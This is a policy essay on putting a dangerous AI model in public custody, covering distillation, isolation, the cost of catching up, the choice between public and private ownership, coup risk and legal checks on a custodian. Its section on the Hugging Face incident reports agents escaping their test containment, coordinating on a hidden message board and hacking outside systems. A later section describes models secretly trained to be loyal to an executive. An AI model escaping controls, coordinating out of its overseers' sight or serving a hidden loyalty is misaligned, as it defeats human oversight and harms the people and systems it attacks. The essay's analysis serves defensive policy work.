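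A distilled copy is usually worse than the original. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained this way copied a stronger model's style much better than its knowledge. Dangerous skills may be even harder to copy if the original refuses to show them. In a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open model on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why. Perhaps Kimi K3 was trained on the answers of a model that refused such tasks, although weaker training would produce the same result.

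Nobody can take back answers that are already on other people's computers. A service that generates 168 billion tokens a day produces about 15 trillion in 90 days, roughly as much text as DeepSeek used to train the model underneath R1. Some of it will end up on public websites, and developers may then train later models on it without intending to distil anything.

Custody can stop or greatly reduce the supply of new answers. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model's outputs as assets that need protection because rivals can use them to distil the model. Each of the 300 vetted researchers would receive about 4.3 million tokens a day, so a dishonest one would need about two and a half years to collect 4 billion. The custodian logs every request, so it could spot attempts to go faster. But this works best for a model that was never released to the public. Under Avin's scheme, the model would have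 been on the market for years before the transfer, and anyone who wanted to distil it would already have done so.

### What the Hugging Face incident means for isolation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a model might break a custodian's isolation from the inside. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The company attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased internal research model.

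Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the models, running as many separate agents, had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to work out how to get past a hacking test.

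CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, dates the behaviour behind the incident to May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks before the incident, the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. OpenAI had built the models and employed the people who understood them best. A public laboratory that had received a model a few months earlier would be less likely to recognise that something was wrong.

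The agents could reach the internet only because a route to it existed. A custodian should cut the physical connection rather than rely on software to block it. Any limit on outgoing data also has to apply to the whole site rather than to each agent. If a custodian allowed each agent 1 gigabyte, 1,200 agents could together send out 1.2 terabytes, more than the size of the 1-terabyte model.

Disconnecting a model from outside networks doesn't isolate it completely, because people still carry its answers out of the building. If a researcher takes a program the model wrote and runs it on an ordinary office computer, the model has affected a machine outside. The custodian would have to inspect code before it left, but a sufficiently capable model might write code whose real purpose the inspectors couldn't see.

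A custodian would also recreate some of the conditions of the July tests, because its researchers would often have to lift safeguards to study the model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the monitoring OpenAI uses for its public products would have identified the agents' actions as unsafe. So a custodian that turned off the model's refusals for an experiment should leave the monitoring on.

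Isolation only limits what a model can reach. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI blamed the incident on the models' own behaviour, or alignment, as much as on security. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI's plans therefore include changes to how it trains its models. A custodian without the developer's team would find such changes difficult to make. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against spies to help with a misaligned model, but their draft doesn't yet include measures specifically for one.

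A public body can switch the model off, which a company with customers can't easily do. A model in sealed storage can't attack anything, so if the danger is the model's own behaviour, a custodian should run it only for experiments that justify the risk.

### How soon rivals catch up

Even perfect security would protect only one model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been an average of four months behind the best closed models on its general index since January.

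The gap between open and closed models is a little wider for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber abilities at 6 to 7 months. These figures may understate the gap, since developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and Kimi K3's results suggest that the hardest skills take longer to match. Other closed developers may catch up sooner than open ones.

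How quickly a poorer rival could follow depends on how fast training costs fall, which is disputed. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly 3 times a year. Their uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a fall of about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4 times a year. Chips also get cheaper, so a total fall in cost of 6 times a year is possible, though near the fast end. But some of the gains may appear only in very large training runs that a poorer rival couldn't afford.

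If a model costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it costs

$1 billion / rᵗ.

| Time since the original | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $693 million | $550 million |
| 1 year | $333 million | $167 million |
| 18 months | $192 million | $68 million |
| 2 years | $111 million | $28 million |

A group with $100 million could afford to replicate the model after about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. These figures account for only the final training run, so failed attempts, experiments and salaries would add to the cost. The group would also have to learn the better methods, some of which are secret. But know-how leaks more easily than weights do. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can give away a useful technique in a brief conversation.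 The researchers who built the model would still be free to have such conversations.

Open models have been catching up after four months, when replication would still cost more than half the original price (first row of the table), so falling costs alone can't explain how they do it. The developers of the best open models must have large budgets, work that was already under way, help from distillation, or some mixture of these. Once one of them publishes its weights, a group with $100 million doesn't have to train its own model.

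Even a few months of custody can be very useful. Software companies could use the model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had anything similar. The AI Security Institute has warned, according to The Decoder, that the shrinking gap gives defenders less time to prepare. Custody might lengthen the gap slightly by denying rivals a model to distil. But rivals start catching up when the model first appears. If audits and lawsuits delayed the transfer by six months, open models would, on Epoch's general average, have caught up two months before it took place.

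To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for longer, a government would have to stop other developers from training or publishing models that have it. The government would have to tighten this rule regularly. If a model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train today and methods become three times as efficient each year, an equivalent model will take about 10²⁵ in two years, so a limit based on today's figure would miss it. The rule would also have to bind developers in China, who publish many of the leading open models. Without such a rule, the government would face the same decision about another developer's model within months, unless that developer had already published the weights.

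## Would a public owner be safer than a private one?

A public owner would have no investors pressing it to release a dangerous model, which is an advantage over a company. But a government has police, intelligence services and an army, so it could do far more harm if it misused the model. Whether a transfer makes people safer depends largely on what stops the new owner from misusing it. The recent debate about public ownership is mostly about whole companies, so it is of little help here.

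### The case for public ownership

The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalising the AI companies in a column published on October 30, 2026. He began with Anthropic's draft bill, which he claims would let a model kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That is a harsh reading of the bill, which uses the figure as a threshold for one emergency power. He also cited Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic because he thought it was gambling with people's lives. Because outsiders can't inspect the labs, Ackerman thinks they can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to inflate share prices before a stock market listing. Either way, he doesn't want a few executives to control the technology.

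Some readers took the column for a bailout proposal. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act for the confiscation. That Act has contained no power to requisition property since 1953, and the Constitution requires compensation. In an earlier essay for Forever Wars, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman conceded that the Act might not permit outright nationalisation. He proposed waiting until the companies needed a rescue and then setting terms just short of confiscation. He also hoped that the courts would defer to the president, and suggested adding judges to the Supreme Court if they didn't. But courts too weak to stop a president from taking a model might also be too weak to stop him from misusing it.

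In May 2026, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, made a narrower proposal to nationalise parts of the industry. DBS's *Kopi Time E178*, an episode of Baig's podcast, lists their arguments as public safety, strategic importance, distributional fairness and "common imperative". Khanna's *Who should own AI?* (2026) restates their case at more length before disagreeing with it. In Khanna's summary, they argue that states control nuclear technology because it can supply either electricity or bombs, and that AI may have a comparable double use. They also argue that a handful of companies are building systems that whole economies may soon run on, which could give those companies political power too. Finally, they argue that the public deserves a share of the profits because public money funded much of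 the early research and everyone's data went into the training.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders set up their companies because they feared what Google and Meta would do with AI. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that both companies then came to be driven by the same market incentives as Google and Meta. If Schneier and Sanders are right, replacing the executives with better people wouldn't help for long.

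The argument about commercial pressure applies fully to a single model. A public body with a fixed budget doesn't need to sell access or match a rival's launch date, and it can keep a model in sealed storage cheaply. It would still face pressure from researchers and agencies that wanted to use the model. Los Alamos faced this pressure when its copy of o3 arrived.

Democratic accountability is harder to carry over to a custodian. Schneier's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* argues that political oversight and public participation can "in principle" produce more democratic results when a government designs its own models. That could work for a model that everybody uses. But a custodian receives a model somebody else designed and would keep many of its uses secret, so voters couldn't punish officials for decisions they never hear about.

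The arguments about profits, jobs and inequality support public ownership of a whole company, or a tax, rather than custody of a single model. A locked-up model earns no profits to share, and taking it off the market won't save an office worker's job while similar models are still for sale. Custody also wouldn't make public institutions independent of foreign companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Italy's Five Star Movement wants state-run AI to free public institutions from Big Tech's influence, but that would require a model that civil servants could use every day.

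### The case against public ownership

Adam Thierer makes a broad case against government ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try ideas and competition shows which ones work. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would instead have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer expects this to harm innovation, competitiveness and free speech, and prefers broad taxes or general regulations.

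Most of this doesn't apply to a finished model, because the developer keeps its staff and can go on inventing. The threat of a transfer could still discourage investment. If developers expected the government to take one model in 20 without paying, the average return on a model would fall by 5%, or by more if the government took the most valuable ones. Fair compensation would remove most of this effect.

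Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) points out that politicians have misjudged which technology companies would stay powerful. In 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to treat companies such as Facebook as utilities, and teenagers then drifted away from Facebook without government intervention. This is a good reason not to take over a company for its market power. It matters less for a model that can help somebody design a pathogen, because the model can do that even if it has few customers.

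Khanna wants the state to regulate AI companies rather than own them. He sees no case for nationalising start-ups that build applications, and treats chips and data centres as a supply problem. He thinks the safety argument for nationalisation is strongest for frontier models, but expects nationalised labs to produce slower and less capable AI because bureaucracies favour caution over experiment. That caution would help a custodian, which doesn't need to invent anything. Khanna also objects that nobody can fence off AI like uranium when it has already leaked onto millions of laptops. That is true of open models, but a closed model's weights may never have left the developer's servers. His approach would leave them there, which is fine as long as the developer can protect them and obeys the regulator.

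A stronger argument for private ownership, independent of markets, is that a company can refuse a government's request and keep its weights, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted Claude without limits on mass domestic surveillance. The head of a public laboratory who refused the same request would probably lose the job.

### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owned half of an AI company, as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill proposes, would lose money whenever it restricted that company's products. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's value in June at more than $850 billion, so half the company was worth at least $425 billion. A safety order that cut the share price by 10% would have cost the public fund $42.5 billion. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspect that companies offer the government shares for this reason, expecting to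 get back more in favourable policies than they give away.

Public custody of one model removes most of the financial conflict of interest, but an agency that supervises its own laboratory still has reasons to overlook problems there. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. Even after that, the government largely policed its own weapons plants. In June 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a federal plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, to investigate illegal handling of hazardous waste. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

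Rocky Flats may not be an exception. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them for it. These were mostly local bodies with tight budgets, so a well-funded national laboratory might do better. But the study is direct evidence against assuming that a public owner is more careful because it doesn't seek a profit.

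Private developers have a conflict of interest similar to a public owner's, because they write their own danger thresholds and decide whether their models have crossed them. But a fine is a weaker penalty for a public laboratory than for a company, because it only moves money between public accounts. A custody law should therefore give a separate regulator the power to switch off the custodian's machines.

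### What the polls show

In June 2026, the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults, according to its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69% supported requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. The sampling error is about two points, or somewhat more after weighting. A larger share of respondents, 81%, wanted the government to be able to block the release of AI systems that are too risky, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*.

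Support for public ownership may not extend beyond AI. Opinion Today (2026) lists a CNBC poll from July that found voters wary of government ownership in companies. But Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in most groups, more voters have come to fear large technology companies than big government. None of these questions was about a government holding one dangerous model, and people who want a share of OpenAI's profits might not trust officials to run its most dangerous product.

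### How AI could help a small group seize power

The gravest worry about a holder of advanced AI is that they could use it to seize power, a risk that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

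The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. A company executive could secretly train a model to serve his interests, and the model could pass this loyalty on to its successors as AI took over more of the training. Or a few people could have exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design.

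This is a forecast, and in 2026 people still staff the armies and ministries. Sole access is the most immediate of these dangers, because developers already withhold some models from the public. A few executives at the developer already decide how to use an unreleased model, and transferring custody would give that decision to a few officials.

Intelligence and military agencies would soon ask those officials for access to a model withheld for being too good at hacking, because they would want to use that ability. The agencies would also be hard to keep out, since a custodian would probably need their help to guard the weights against foreign spies.

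An earlier case shows how such agencies treat a dangerous ability that only they have. The National Security Agency (NSA) found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and, according to *The Washington Post*, used it for more than five years without telling the company. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to hit computers without the fix, and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. A custodian's model might find hundreds of such flaws, and the agencies would press the custodian to keep some of them secret.

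### Custody compared with several competing companies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four companies have equally capable models, and each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone in charge tries to use its model to seize power. The chance of an attempt somewhere is about 4 in 1,000 per year. If one public body held the only such model and was as likely as any one company to misuse it, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. Public custody would therefore be safer unless an attempt from inside the government was more than four times as likely to succeed as one from inside a company.

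A public owner would probably be safer than a private one, but a president would be better placed to seize power than a company executive. The executive would have no army, and his competitors could use their own models to expose him or defend against him. A president already commands the armed forces, and many people would obey him out of habit. In April 1992, Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's backing.

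But taking a single model wouldn't give a government a monopoly, because other developers would keep theirs and open models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones. A custodian's advantage might therefore last less than a year, so the extra risk from one transfer is probably modest in a country with working courts. That risk grows if the government takes every new model that reaches the same level or forbids other developers from training one. Such measures are also the only way to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long, so the more effectively custody keeps the ability from outsiders, the more power it gives the people who control the models.

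Custody offers little protection against a loyalty that the developer has hidden in the model. A public laboratory without full training records would struggle to find it, and a model on a government network might be able to leak more valuable secrets. A custodian that trains no new models would at least not pass the loyalty on to later ones. The law should also forbid the custodian from retraining the model to obey particular officials.

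A limit on chips helps less than one might expect. The research service in the earlier example has 448 chips, which could write about 4.2 billion tokens a day if they ran continuously. If a person at a desk thinks and writes the equivalent of 100,000 tokens a day, that matches the output of 42,000 people. Even if the model needs ten times as many tokens for the same work, it matches 4,200 people, and unlike human staff, it would not leak information or resign. A model in sealed storage is much safer in this respect, because its chips run for only a few weeks a year.

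### Limits on a public holder

A statute could list the purposes for which the custodian may run the model and make any other use a crime. A similar law limits the US Census Bureau to using people's answers for statistics. During the Second World War, Congress suspended that protection, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A list of purposes would restrain officials acting on their own, but a frightened legislature could change it.

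If the holder is separate from the users, an agency has to request answers and can't take them directly. Since 2015, American phone companies have kept their own call records, and the NSA has needed a court order to get any. In 2018, the agency announced that it had received records it had no authority to collect, and that it was deleting everything it had obtained this way since 2015. So a separate holder can still hand over too much by mistake. The bigger risk for a model is that the holder and the users answer to the same minister, who can order the holder to give the users whatever they want. An independent board whose members the president can't dismiss at will would be a better holder than a department.

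Another safeguard is to require several parties to approve each use. In Britain, a minister and a judge must both approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. But in 2023, a tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had for years unlawfully held some of the data it collected and had failed to tell the people who approved its warrants. A second approver adds little if both approvers rely on what the applicant tells them, so a custodian's approvers would need their own technical staff. They would also have to approve projects rather than single requests, because hundreds of researchers would send too many requests to review one by one.

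Bostrom's idea of dividing cryptographic keys among several parties would make approval harder to bypass. Some keys should be outside the executive branch, perhaps with a court and the opposition in the legislature. The president could still order staff to copy the weights to other machines, but that would require people willing to break the law and enough chips elsewhere to run the model.

Inspectors could check the custodian's logs and interview its staff. American departments have inspectors general who do this, and one found that the NSA was still leaving server racks unlocked years after Edward Snowden's leak. In January 2025, however, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. In September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them. An inspector of a dangerous model should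 have a fixed term and report to somebody other than the president. The custodian's system should also automatically send the inspector a copy of every log entry, so that its staff can't choose what to include.

Courts could review sensitive uses in advance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does this for spying inside the United States, usually in secret and after hearing only the government's side. In 2016 and 2017, it approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. A court for AI models would need a lawyer who had full access to the evidence and argued against each application.

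Regular reports to the legislature would let elected politicians see how the custodian was using the model, but if the reports were secret, the politicians couldn't tell the public about misuse. Congress's intelligence committees receive secret reports from the spy agencies. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on one of these committees, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and added that it didn't do so wittingly. Wyden knew this was false but couldn't reveal why, because the programme was classified. The public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked the documents in June. The custodian should therefore also have to publish some basic numbers, such as how many people used the model, for how many hours, and for which agencies.

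Finally, custody could end on a fixed date unless the legislature extended it. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. For more than 45 years, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Renewal is easy when the person who benefits from a power also decides whether to keep it, so a custody law should require the legislature to approve any extension, preferably by more than a simple majority. The law should also specify what happens to the model if the vote fails. Returning the weights to the developer or publishing them could be dangerous, and legislators who feared either outcome would keep voting to extend. If the model were deleted by default, they could let custody end without putting the model back into use.
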